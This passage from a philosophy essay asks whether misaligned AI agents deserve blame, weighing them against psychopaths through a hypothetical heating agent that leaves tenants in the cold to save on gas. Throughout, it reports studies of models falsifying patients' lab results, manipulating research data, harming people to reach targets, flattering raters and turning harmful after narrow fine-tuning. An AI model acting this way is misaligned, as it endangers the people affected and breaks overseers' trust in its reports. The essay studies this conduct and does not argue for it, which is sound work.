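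In one scenario, a model had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial. The hospital's records contained 55 patients, but 25 had a laboratory result just above the permitted limit. Minimax-M2.7 overwrote those 25 results with invented ones. In a real trial, patients could have received a drug that was unsafe for them.

The 2026 version of the study covers 12 models. A panel of other AI models judged whether each run contained an intentional violation. The panel found none in Claude Opus 4.7's 80 runs, but found them in 63% of Grok 4.20's runs and in at least a quarter of the runs for most models. Newer models were not reliably better; the rate rose from 6% for GPT-5.1 to 21% for GPT-5.5. Violations did not depend on a direct order, since Grok still broke the rules in 56% of the runs that only pressured it.

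Li and colleagues then showed the models what they had done and asked them to judge it. Eleven models had committed violations, in 298 runs altogether, and in 247 of those runs (83%) the model judged its own conduct unethical. The researchers call this "deliberative misalignment", and it looks very much like knowing that an act is wrong and not caring.

But the models gave these verdicts afterwards, in a separate session where they were told to act as a judge. A man who loses his temper may also agree the next day that he behaved badly, even if he didn't think so at the time. The researchers suggest that concentrating on a target can stop a model from retrieving the relevant rules. If that happened in some runs, the models in those runs would resemble Shoemaker's absorbed party host. An experimenter could rule this out by asking the model, just before it has the chance to act, whether the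 act is permissible. The question might change what the model did next, but that would be evidence that its moral judgement can guide it.

Models manipulated the data in 67% of runs when preparing a paper for a journal, but in under 5% when preparing an application to renew a research grant, with nearly the same task and tools. A model that gave no weight to honesty would have had the same reason to cheat in both cases, unless it thought the grant agency was more likely to catch it.

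### Models that narrow training has made worse

In the experiments so far, the pressure to do harm came from the instructions. Developers can also change a model's dispositions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

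The effect is real but varies with the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that in the original study the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on one set of questions but 6% on the 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also make a model somewhat less safe, so a fair test has to compare models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code.

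Training on other data can have stronger effects. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the models' worst answers rose from 0.07 to 0.71. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness also rose, then fell when the researchers retrained the models on the correct answers.

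One explanation is that a model learns to write as many different characters, and further training selects among them. If the training examples show an assistant giving bad advice, the most likely reason is that the assistant is malicious, so the model becomes more inclined to write as a malicious assistant would on other subjects too. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tried to produce such a character deliberately by fine-tuning models on items from questionnaires that measure psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. As few as 36 items shifted the models' answers on other tests in ways that resembled the results of people with these traits.

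Calling these models artificial psychopaths would be hasty. Human writing contains detailed portraits of callous people, and a model that has learned to answer one questionnaire like a callous person can use those portraits to answer the next. This shows how easily training can bring out a callous character, but not that the model is missing an ability, as the idealised psychopath is. Vaugrante's retraining experiment also suggests that much of the change is reversible.

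The character is not always consistent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful material. After training on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice, the model's answers nearly always likened it to a description of a misaligned AI. After training on insecure code or on harmful legal or security advice, its answers likened it to a description of an aligned AI in every run. Yet the legal and security versions were among the most harmful. For each of them, the worst of ten answers was harmful on more than 90% of the questions.

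The most important question for the comparison with psychopaths is whether these models can still tell right from wrong. There seems to be no direct test of this, such as checking whether an altered model that gives a tenant dangerous advice still classifies that advice as dangerous. In the closest experiment, Weckauff and colleagues asked the altered models to rate answers for harmfulness, and the models rated harmful answers too low and harmless ones too high. A malicious character might do this because it considers harmful advice normal, but the researchers point out that any unsure rater who stayed near the middle of the scale would do the same.

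Vaugrante's results give some indirect evidence that models keep their moral knowledge after becoming harmful, since a model that then calls itself harmful still seems to use the word in roughly the ordinary way. But a model playing a villain might describe itself as one simply because villains in stories do.

A better experiment would give the altered and unaltered versions of a model the same moral cases and ask each version whether the act is wrong and whether most people would call it wrong. If the altered model correctly predicted other people's verdicts but no longer gave them as its own, it would have something like the knowledge about morality that Levy attributes to psychopaths. If it answered both questions incorrectly, the training would have damaged its knowledge as well as its conduct.

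### Why learning from text need not produce commitment

Language models first learn to predict what comes next in a huge amount of human writing, some of it by people who care about others and some by people who do not. To predict a letter from the daughter of a tenant in hospital, a model has to account for what she would find outrageous about the cold. To predict the landlord's email to his accountant, it has to account for the fact that he would mention only the gas bill. Training rewards accurate predictions of both, and neither requires the model to share the writer's values.

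Later training makes a model favor some moral views over others, because developers reward answers that human raters prefer or that conform to a written set of principles. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) observe that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that a capable model without it does not show the same agreement. This fits the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal.

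Even this later training may reward the appearance of commitment. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that training on human ratings has brought models' answers closer to human values but has also produced sycophancy, a tendency to say what the rater wants to hear. A model that gave weight to tenants' health and one that merely predicted which answers raters would approve of could receive the same rewards. They might behave differently only when nobody was rating them, or when they were given a target that conflicted with tenants' health.

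*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that how the text from a model's first stage of training portrays AI systems affects the model's default behavior. But all four models in the study became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including one whose training text contained extra material about well-behaved AI.

### What a model's written reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning may not show why they acted. When Minimax-M2.7 falsified the patients' laboratory results, it wrote that the 25 high values "might be data entry errors" and that it needed to correct them. There was no evidence of errors. These patients were unusual only in that their results were slightly too high for the trial.

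If the model really believed the values were errors, it made a factual mistake, which can excuse what it did. If it called them errors because it needed 20 more patients, the explanation was a pretext. The written reasoning looks the same in either case. Rerunning the scenario with a target of 30 patients instead of 50 would help distinguish the two. If the model then left the records alone, concern about errors was probably not its reason for changing them the first time.

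Models' explanations also seem to depend on when they give them. In a study of more than 50 models and 640 versions of the trolley problem, models appealed more to duties when reasoning before they answered, and more to consequences when explaining their answers afterwards. At least some of these accounts must leave out part of what produced the answer.

Written reasoning does have one advantage over the explanations people give afterwards, because the model produces it before acting and can use it in deciding what to do. In *ManagerBench*, letting Gemini reason for longer raised the rate at which it protected people from 34% to 56%. Thinking about the harm may have helped, but some of the gain may also reflect how the test was scored. The version with less room to reason often failed to answer in the required format, and the researchers counted those failures against it.

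### How close any system comes to the heating agent

In the tests of choice, Qwen-3-8B comes closest to the heating agent. It rated the harmful options as clearly worse for people but still chose them in about nine cases out of ten. Yet Qwen, like every other model that Simhi and colleagues tested, became more careful when a choice would harm 15% of the people affected instead of 5%, whereas the heating agent would choose the same way no matter how many tenants would fall ill.

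The heating agent's goal also came from training, whereas the models in these tests got their targets from their instructions. The amount of harm the models would do to reach those targets varied greatly with the wording and the setting. Gemini behaved almost exactly like the heating agent once it had been told that nothing else mattered, but only because of that one sentence in its instructions, and the landlord's lack of consideration could not be removed by deleting a sentence.

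Training gives emergently misaligned models harmful dispositions that persist across conversations. This makes them more like the heating agent, but nobody has shown that they still judge moral questions accurately, as it does. They also tend to endorse prejudice and give dangerous advice, whereas the heating agent answers its tenants truthfully.

No system in these studies combines all the heating agent's features, though each has appeared separately in some form. A developer might be able to combine them by fine-tuning a capable model to put costs before people in thousands of management decisions, while also training it to keep answering moral questions correctly. Since Weckauff and colleagues found preliminary signs that models encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment separately, training might well be able to change a model's behaviour without changing the answers it gives.

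## Whether blame requires emotion or consciousness

An AI that spoke and acted exactly like the heating agent would still differ from the landlord, who can feel cold, boredom and pain. There is no good evidence that any AI system feels anything. Some philosophers think an AI without feelings can't be blamed, while others think a capable enough system could be a moral agent without them. Psychopaths are relevant to this dispute because they have feelings but apparently lack the ones that stop most people from hurting each other.

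### What psychopaths and AI agents share

Journalists have been calling AI psychopathic for years. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Nerantzi (2025) asks what the comparison means and what follows from it.

Nerantzi thinks psychopaths and AI agents both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and do not share other people's feelings. Nerantzi also thinks both are instrumentally rational, meaning good at finding ways to achieve their goals. A language model has learned about guilt from words. Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath whom Nerantzi quotes, similarly wrote that there was a whole range of emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination".

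Many people with the diagnosis are too impulsive to count as good planners. Nerantzi therefore limits the comparison to "successful" or subclinical psychopaths, who have the emotional and interpersonal traits but little of the antisocial behaviour. The AI systems in the comparison are those designed to choose whatever action best achieves a given goal. Such a system might blackmail its opponent to win at chess. The heating agent and the landlord, who runs a block of flats and monitors the fines, both fit this description.

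However, this restriction weakens the evidence. Nerantzi relies partly on Blair's 1995 experiment to show that psychopaths have moral deficits, but Blair tested patients in psychiatric hospitals. Even if his disputed results are sound, people who hold jobs in finance may differ from these patients.

Nerantzi accepts that psychopaths are sentient (able to feel pleasure and pain) and that AI systems are not known to be. The landlord feels no guilt because his emotions are abnormal, and the heating agent because it has no feelings at all. Nerantzi still finds the comparison useful because both are rational agents without moral emotions. That seems right if guilt matters because it makes people take harm seriously, since a lack of guilt would then matter whatever its cause. But anyone who thinks blame requires consciousness will say that consciousness is the most important difference between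 the two.

### The argument from consistency

Most people who write about AI deny that it can be morally or criminally responsible, partly on the ground that it lacks moral emotions. But courts convict psychopaths and rarely accept psychopathy as grounds for an insanity defence. Nerantzi argues that these positions are hard to combine. If a lack of moral emotions is a reason to excuse the heating agent, it is also a reason to excuse the landlord.

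Critics of AI responsibility usually give several reasons for their view. They might say that the heating agent has no moral emotions, no consciousness and no goals that it chose for itself. A critic who thinks a lack of moral emotions is enough to exempt an agent has to excuse a landlord who has none, but a critic who thinks only the whole combination is enough can still blame him. The argument for excusing the landlord also applies less well to real psychopaths, many of whom may have some sympathy for others.

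The case against exempting the heating agent assumes that courts are right to convict psychopaths. Sinnott-Armstrong holds that accountability is the kind of responsibility that matters for criminal punishment, and he thinks psychopaths lack it. He can therefore regard their convictions as mistakes and exempt the heating agent on the same grounds.

Even for those who accept the convictions, Nerantzi claims only that they remove an obstacle to holding AI responsible. The heating agent might still not qualify as responsible, either because it is not conscious or for some other reason.

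Nerantzi also suggests that people who would hold both psychopaths and AI responsible are committed to judging agents by external criteria, such as their behaviour and how their communities see them. This does not fit attributionists such as Talbert, who blame the landlord for the attitude his act expresses. An attitude is as internal as an emotion, so they still have to ask whether the heating agent has such an attitude.

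### Convicting an AI without moral emotions

Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, apply the comparison with psychopaths to criminal responsibility. They imagine a medical robot that gives a patient a fatal drug. In one version, the robot does not know he is allergic to it. In the other, it knows the drug will kill him and gives it anyway, perhaps to save the cost of an expensive treatment. A human who acted as the robot does in the second version would have committed homicide. The robot's reasoning in that version is much like the heating agent's.

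Lagioia and Sartor consider whether criminal responsibility requires an agent to be aware of its actions and their effects, to understand the relevant norms and penalties, and to have a moral motive for complying. They think AI systems can have this awareness, and that some can take norms and penalties into account. A system with no moral motive would resemble what the legal philosopher Antony Duff calls a "partial psychopath", who can reason about his own interests but not about morality. The law generally holds such people responsible, so Lagioia and Sartor conclude that it need not require moral motivation from an AI either.

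Some legal scholars object that punishing people who cannot understand that their acts are wrong violates their fundamental rights. Lagioia and Sartor reply that this objection applies to AI systems only if we think they have such rights. Their reply may show that punishing the heating agent would not be unfair to it, but it does not help show that the agent is responsible, because smashing a faulty boiler is not unfair to the boiler either, and a boiler is not responsible for anything.

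Lagioia and Sartor do not think these abilities alone would make an AI criminally liable. The law would also have to treat it as a legal person, at least in the limited sense of giving it duties and penalties for breaching them. They would base that decision on practical grounds, such as whether legal personhood would deter harm.

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, also argue that an AI could be criminally culpable without being a moral agent, but they rely mainly on a comparison with corporations. They define legal culpability as showing insufficient regard for the interests and values the law protects. According to Nerantzi, they think the law could treat some AI systems as having the functional equivalent of the reasoning this requires. The heating agent would be a plausible candidate, since it considers the price of gas but gives the tenants' health no weight.

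Abbott and Sarch explicitly do not claim that AI systems are morally responsible. Legal institutions have their own purposes, so legal culpability can differ from blameworthiness. They also do not recommend punishing AI, even when no identifiable person is criminally to blame. They expect that modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring most of the benefits of punishing AI. Punishing AI could also lead to what they call "rights creep", in which giving AI systems legal duties encourages demands to give them rights.

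*'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) argues that penalties can deter an AI that nobody can meaningfully blame, because it will weigh them against what it stands to gain. For example, the heating agent would leave the heat on if the expected fine were larger than the saving on gas. Schlick would have considered this a good reason to call the agent responsible, but it doesn't show whether the daughter's resentment would be fitting.

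### Véliz's argument from sentience

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no conscious experience. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines zombies that give to charity, betray their friends and assault people just as we do. Véliz suggests that algorithms are similar because they make decisions that help or harm people but feel nothing. Véliz argues that neither can be a moral agent, because moral agency requires sentience.

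Véliz mainly argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. A person need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but a zombie has never felt any. If you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it is hurting you, and it moves, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave. The heating agent might know more about pneumonia than most doctors, but on this view it would not understand what it had done to the tenants.

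Véliz also follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs cannot motivate people to act morally without feelings. When we think of injuring someone, for instance, we may flinch because we remember what pain is like. To an AI that feels nothing, values would only be "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight.

Finally, Véliz argues that punishing a robot would be "mere staging". Locking it in a cell would not punish it, because it does not value its freedom. Véliz adds that blaming algorithms could let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. That is a good reason to keep investigating the heating agent's developers, but it does not show that the agent is blameless, because blame can be shared, as it can between two people who commit a burglary together.

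Some of Véliz's supporting claims are now outdated. In 2021, Véliz wrote that people could only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Language models now often change their answers when a user points out something relevant, and the models in Simhi's tests became more careful when more people were at risk. But Véliz can reply that a system without feelings would still not be responding to these facts as reasons, however well it adjusted to them.

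Véliz argues that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, because moral emotions may also be necessary. This allows Véliz to doubt that psychopaths are full moral agents while accepting that they are sentient. Véliz also suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people, citing research that links callousness to a high tolerance for pain. But someone who tolerates pain well may still know what it is like, as the landlord would if he felt a radiator burn his hand but hardly minded.

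### Semler's moral agent without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent but has no conscious experience. Semler accepts that the robot would need information it could use in memory and reasoning, but argues that it would not need to feel anything. The argument covers four capacities that moral agents are supposed to need.

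- **Intentional action.** An agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions, and these need not involve any feeling. There is nothing it is like to believe that Switzerland is a country, and someone can want a pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling a pang of desire.
- **Moral concepts.** The robot would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.
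- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** Suppose the quickest way home would injure a bystander. An agent has to notice the injury, count it as a reason against that route, and be able to choose another. Feelings help people to do this, but Semler sees no reason why the robot could not do it without them.
- **Moral understanding.** Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and apply it to similar cases. Semler argues that these are abilities to reason, and do not require experience.

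Semler disagrees most sharply with Véliz about what understanding requires. Véliz could say that the robot's explanations would be empty because it had never felt anything bad. Semler replies that having felt one bad thing does little to help us understand other bad experiences. Having been sad, for example, is not enough to understand depression. We also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

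These examples are inconclusive because everyone in them has felt pain. Even if we cannot imagine an octopus's pain, we may still rely on our own to understand that pain is bad for whoever has it. Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, since no known agent has moral understanding without consciousness, and says that those who agree with Véliz now have to explain what a little experience would add.

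One possible explanation is that someone who has felt pain knows from experience that it is bad. The robot might know this only as an atheist knows what a religion forbids, which is how Levy thinks psychopaths know about morality. But the landlord has been cold and ill, so he also knows from experience that cold and illness are bad for the person who suffers them. If he still does not see his tenants' illness as a reason to leave the heat on, then having felt pain is not enough to produce the moral belief that Levy thinks psychopaths lack.

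Semler argues that people sometimes act morally for reasons other than feeling good or avoiding feeling bad. Most philosophers reject the view that everyone always acts for their own pleasure. Semler's argument does not quite answer Véliz, because a feeling can move us without being our goal. A father who hears his child scream may run to her because he is alarmed, but his goal is to help her, not to calm himself down.

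Semler also suggests that a robot without consciousness could desire that other people be well off. Brain damage provides some evidence that decisions depend on feeling. Nerantzi describes Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery, and was then helpless even when choosing a doctor's appointment. But this is evidence about how human brains make decisions. If AI systems feel nothing, their ability to pursue goals shows that not every decision-maker needs feelings.

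Véliz would deny that a goal without feeling behind it is a real motive. Even if Semler is right that such a goal can be one, the heating agent has no desire for its tenants to do well. Semler acknowledges that the argument will not persuade those whose theories of responsibility make emotions central, as Shoemaker's does with empathy.

### Keshet on language models

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not responsible for anything, because a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does. This requires it to recognise its actions as its own and to have intrinsic intentionality, which means that its thoughts are about things regardless of how anyone else interprets them. Keshet thinks language models have neither capacity.

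Keshet compares a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The thought is about a dog, and if there is no dog, the person is mistaken. The reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model's words are like the thermometer's reading. The model writes by repeatedly calculating which pieces of text are likely to come next and picking one, often partly at random.

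On this view, if the heating agent works as language models do, it made no moral judgement when it called its act seriously wrong. The landlord's thoughts, by contrast, are about his tenants, and he knows that he closed the valves. Keshet could therefore blame him and exempt the heating agent without mentioning moral emotions, and Nerantzi's consistency argument allows this.

Keshet is right that picking a word at random is not making a choice. But a developer can set a model to pick the most likely continuation every time, and we would still have to ask whether it is an agent. Describing a system statistically also does not show that it cannot respond to reasons. We could describe a landlord's brain entirely in terms of nerve cells, and she might still have left the heat on for her tenants' sake.

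Keshet therefore needs a further reason to think that nothing in a model is about anything *for the model*. Lagioia and Sartor propose that a system believes a fact if the fact puts it into a state that helps it act accordingly. The heating agent meets this standard when it detects that a flat is cold and uses the information to predict who will fall ill. A thermometer does not, because it does nothing with its reading. Keshet would answer that a state can play this role in a system without meaning anything to the system. But without an account of what makes a state meaningful to a system, this requirement is hard to distinguish from a requirement of consciousness.

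Keshet also points out that a model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. Experiments can partly test this. The best models in Lazar's coherence test sometimes contradicted themselves, but their preferences were fairly coherent.

### What psychopaths can and cannot test

Arguments about AI and consciousness often conflate three claims: that an agent must be conscious to understand harm, to be motivated by it, and to deserve blame or suffer punishment. One could accept any of these and reject the others. For example, someone might agree with Semler that an agent without feelings could understand why freezing a tenant is wrong, but still think that it could not deserve resentment.

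Studying psychopaths can show what conscious people can do when they have weak moral emotions, but not what an agent without consciousness could do, because all psychopaths are conscious. If the landlord can explain why the cold harms his tenants and apply the explanation to new cases, compassion is not necessary for the kind of understanding that Hills describes. But he might still be relying on his memory of being cold. People born unable to feel physical pain would be a better test of whether such memories matter, though they too can be frightened or lonely.

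Psychopaths seem to be conscious and still care very little about other people's suffering. This shows at most that consciousness is not enough for moral motivation, not that it is necessary. Even a strong link between dulled feelings and callousness would show only how motivation works in humans. An AI that sacrificed its own target to protect strangers when it thought nobody was watching would be better evidence for Semler's view, if we could be confident that it felt nothing.

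The debate about psychopaths bears more directly on whether blame requires moral emotions than on whether it requires consciousness. If Talbert is right that resentment is a fitting response to the landlord, a person can deserve blame without being able to feel guilt. But Talbert's arguments concern wrongdoers who are conscious. Suppose the daughter learned that the landlord was a zombie and had never felt anything. She might go on resenting him, or she might come to see him as she would a broken boiler. We can't determine which response would be fitting from what we know about psychopaths.

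Whether blame requires emotion or consciousness depends partly on what resentment includes. If Rosen is right that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, it makes little sense to resent something that cannot suffer. Graham describes resentment in terms of disrespect alone, but that still leaves the question of whether an agent that feels nothing can be disrespectful.

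A fine might change the heating agent's plans, but if the agent feels nothing and values nothing, Véliz would say the fine has not punished it. The landlord would hate to go to prison, so a court can punish him, whether or not it should. But someone who can't be punished can still deserve blame, like the greedy landlord who died in the car crash.

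## How the conditions apply to a misaligned AI

We will assume, for the sake of argument, that the heating agent has beliefs and goals, and that its lack of feelings does not exempt it from blame. Keshet would reject the first assumption, even for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The discussion depends on it, however, because an agent without beliefs or goals cannot know that an act is wrong or respond to a reason against it.

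Artificial agents easily meet the control and knowledge conditions on culpability in their most general form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent that plays video games has a kind of control, because it adjusts its actions to reach its goal, and a kind of knowledge, because it can tell which actions are likely to work. Yet few people would praise a program for saving the Earth's cities in *Space Invaders*. The program seems to lack, among other things, access to moral reasons. The heating agent can at least describe them, but its culpability depends on whether it knows that its act is wrong and could refrain for that reason.

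### Four versions of the heating agent

When the heating agent said that turning off the heat would be seriously wrong, it may have been forecasting what people would say, or it may have been giving a judgement of its own. Let us call it a forecaster in the one case and a believer in the other. It is movable if there are realistic circumstances in which it would leave the heat on for the tenants' sake, and immovable if there are none. That gives four versions:

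- The immovable forecaster predicts that people will call the act wrong but does not judge it wrong, and nothing about the tenants could make it do otherwise. The idealised psychopath is like this, if Levy is right about him.
- The movable forecaster does not judge the act wrong either, but it could come to see the tenants' illness as a reason and act on it, perhaps if one of them pleaded with it. It resembles the manager who could have realised that her joke would humiliate a colleague.
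- The immovable believer judges that the act is wrong and that it ought not to do it, but could never act on that judgement.
- The movable believer makes the same judgement and could act on it, like an ordinary greedy landlord.

All four would leave the heat on to avoid a large enough fine or bad publicity that threatened to raise costs. That does not make an agent movable, because it would not be acting for the tenants' sake. The original heating agent seems immovable, since it would stick to its plan however many tenants fell ill, but we do not know whether it is a forecaster or a believer.

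### What five philosophers imply about each version

The table applies five accounts of blame to the four versions. The philosophers were writing about people, so every verdict on an AI extends their views. "Stated" means the philosopher gives this verdict on a person of the same kind. "Inferred" means the verdict seems to follow from the philosopher's arguments. Watson and Nelkin write about cruelty, but "callous" better describes an agent that does not want anyone to suffer.

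| Version | Levy | Shoemaker | Watson | Nelkin | Talbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immovable forecaster | Little or no blame (stated) | Disdain fits, anger does not (stated) | Callous, not accountable (stated) | Neither callous nor accountable (stated) | Resentment fits (stated) |
| Movable forecaster | Reduced blame (inferred) | Anger fits (inferred) | Accountable (inferred) | Accountable (stated) | Resentment fits (stated) |
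| Immovable believer | Substantial blame (inferred) | Anger does not fit (inferred) | Callous, probably not accountable (inferred) | Callous, not accountable (inferred) | Resentment fits (inferred) |
| Movable believer | Full blame (stated) | Anger fits (stated) | Accountable (stated) | Callous and accountable (stated) | Resentment fits (stated) |

The five disagree most about the immovable forecaster, which most resembles a psychopath. It may be easier to excuse than a psychopath, because its single interest in low costs makes it more like Watson's Psychlops, which considers only flavour. It is nobody's colleague or relative, and it does not oppose people's wishes for the sake of it, so Watson might agree with Nelkin that it is dangerous but not callous. Talbert relies partly on the breadth of psychopaths' reasoning, so he might hesitate to blame an agent with a single goal. But if understanding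 a plea and dismissing it is always insulting, having only one goal does not excuse the forecaster.

Levy's excuse for psychopaths who are bad at mental time travel does not easily extend to a misaligned AI. If an AI schedules a building's heating months ahead and can predict which of a tenant's plans a hospital stay will interrupt, it does not obviously have this deficit.

Levy's verdict on the movable forecaster is harder to predict than the others'. The forecaster does not believe that the act is wrong, so it lacks moral knowledge. But Levy says that we typically blame people for such harm because they "are aware, or ought to be aware" of the distinctive kind of distress they cause, and an agent that could have become aware of that distress may be one that ought to have been. However, he has also criticised FitzPatrick's view that avoidable moral ignorance is culpable. "Reduced blame"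 is therefore a guess at his verdict. Shoemaker would probably compare this version to the party host who could have thought of his neighbour's sleep but didn't.

None of the five discusses a clear human example of the immovable believer. This agent registers a moral reason and sets it aside, so on Levy's scale its act has more moral content than a psychopath's. The scale does not depend on whether the agent could have acted on the reason. For Shoemaker, the agent might be like Dick, who knows the drawing contains a rabbit but sees only a duck. The agent could explain why it put the saving first, and so be answerable, but the tenants' health would never strike it as mattering.

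Some philosophers would deny that an immovable believer is possible. Motivational internalists would say that an agent with no motivation to spare the tenants does not really judge the act wrong, and so must be a forecaster. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. They would conclude that an agent that reacts to the price of gas could also react to an illness it recognised as a reason, and so is movable. Ramirez rejects that assumption because of psychopaths, and language models give another reason to doubt it. *Against Coercion* (2026) observes that a model can analyse reasons in depth in what it writes and yet not act on them at all.

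### Knowing that it is wrong and not caring

If the heating agent literally knows that its act is wrong and does not care, it is a believer. Someone might call it a psychopath for that reason, but Nelkin would say that it differs from a psychopath in the respect that matters, because it grasps what is wrong with hurting people. She writes, in a passage that Talbert quotes, that indifference is "only possible when one is aware of something and still does not care". A fuller grasp of the wrong would make the heating agent look more like her indifferent wrongdoer.

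On Levy's account, a forecaster fails the epistemic condition however accurate it becomes, because it has no moral belief. Oddly, if developers taught the agent why freezing people is wrong, and it came to believe this but kept the same goal, it would lose its best excuse even though the tenants would be just as cold.

A misaligned AI that knows moral norms might still have an excuse if it is unable to act on them. It would then have no fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, so Nelkin could call it callous but still consider it unfair to hold it accountable. Not caring would be no excuse by itself, since an ordinary greedy landlord does not care either and is still culpable, so the AI's defender has to show that it could not have cared.

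Talbert would answer that this makes no difference to how the agent regards its tenants. The agoraphobe wants to attend his daughter's wedding and his fear prevents him, but the agent's inability to care does not prevent it from doing anything it wants to do. This is a good reason to think badly of the agent's goals, but it does not answer Nelkin's point about fairness, which one can accept however badly one thinks of those goals.

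### When a prompt changes what the agent does

Developers could find out whether the heating agent is movable by running it again in different circumstances, which nobody can do with the landlord. But Fischer and Ravizza would count only the runs in which the same mechanism operates, and it is not obvious which changes to an AI leave its mechanism the same.

In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2013) apply the rule to Marcia, who has promised to meet a friend at the airport but is too depressed to get off the couch. Her depression shaped the deliberation that kept her at home, so we have to hold it fixed and imagine her, still depressed, smelling smoke or hearing that she will win a million dollars if she goes out for an hour. She would probably get up, so she meets Fischer and Ravizza's minimal standard for reacting to reasons.

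By the same rule, we should hold fixed the heating agent's goal and its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and change the facts it receives. For example, we could send it a message saying that a tenant has asthma. If the agent then leaves the heat on, even though this saves it nothing, it has responded to her asthma.

If a message tells the AI to put tenants' health before costs, however, its obedience tells us little about whether their health could move it. The message might replace the goal that led to the act, like a drug that makes the landlord tender-hearted for an afternoon. Or it might work like an order from an employer. A caretaker who leaves the valves open because the owner told her to has shown that she follows orders, not that a tenant's health could move her.

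The reverse case comes from tests of models as business managers. Gemini almost stopped protecting people once the researchers told it that only the goal mattered. If that sentence is part of the mechanism, Gemini became immovable until someone deleted the sentence. It seems better to treat the sentence as an order that Gemini followed but might have refused, because the same sentence had much less effect on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. People also differ in how far they will follow a bad order, and we do not usually say that the order has become part of how they deliberate.

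The verdict may be different if the AI acts on a hacker's hidden instruction. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Derk Pereboom discusses cases in which someone else deliberately causes a man's actions. Fischer thinks the man can be responsible if the interference happened only at the start of his life, but not if it is direct and immediate, because the mechanism he acts on is then not his own. An instruction that takes over the heating agent for one night looks more like direct manipulation.

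Even when a prompt only supplies facts, a single good response does not show that a model is responsive enough to reasons to be responsible. *Against Coercion* argues that responsible agents, human or artificial, need only weak responsiveness to reasons, and that current language models arguably show some responsiveness already. Its definition of weak responsiveness comes from Fischer and Ravizza, who rejected this standard as too easy to meet. A heating agent that left the heat on only when tenants' messages contained a spelling mistake might meet it. Fischer and Ravizza would look for a pattern in which the agent was more willing to leave the heat on when tenants were sicker, cold spells were longer and the savings from cutting it off were smaller. Models do become more careful when more people are at risk, which is a small part of such a pattern.

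It also matters whether an agent thinks of a reason unaided or has it pointed out. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* reviews some experiments with autistic children which suggest that drawing conclusions from an imagined situation is a different skill from thinking of that situation unaided. In one experiment, children had to say what would have happened if some event had not occurred. Among those who could do this, 44% of the autistic children and 76% of the other children also passed a test that required them to work out for themselves that someone had a false belief. Autistic children did better in a later study in which they were told about the false belief outright.

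A model could have a similar gap. If asking the agent "Is this permissible?" just before it acts makes it leave the heat on, then it can respond to the reason when someone mentions it. But it may still be unable to raise the question by itself, and nobody asked it on the night it turned off the heat.

The ability to respond may also come in degrees. Coates and Swenson compare Marcia with Thomas, who breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a favourite film. They consider Thomas more responsible, and propose measuring the difference by how much the circumstances would have to change for each person to act on a sufficient reason. On this view, a heating agent that would relent after one message from a tenant is more responsible than one that would relent only if everybody in the building were about to die. However, there is no agreed way to compare the size of different kinds of change,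 such as a tearful message and a further five-degree drop in temperature.

### Whether being retrainable is an ability

Suppose the developers retrain the heating agent on a few hundred examples, and it starts to look after its tenants. This does not show that it could have done so during the cold week, because retraining alters the weights, which are part of what Fischer and Ravizza would hold fixed. Similarly, a woman who cannot swim may swim well after a summer of lessons, but we would not blame her for staying on the bank today, when she has only the capacity to learn.

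The retrained system may not be the same agent. The swimmer keeps her memories, her plans and most of what she cares about, whereas the heating agent cared about only one thing, and retraining has replaced it. We do not need to settle this, because if the developers have made a different agent, its good behaviour is no evidence of what the old one could do. If it is the same agent, it has gained an ability it did not have before.

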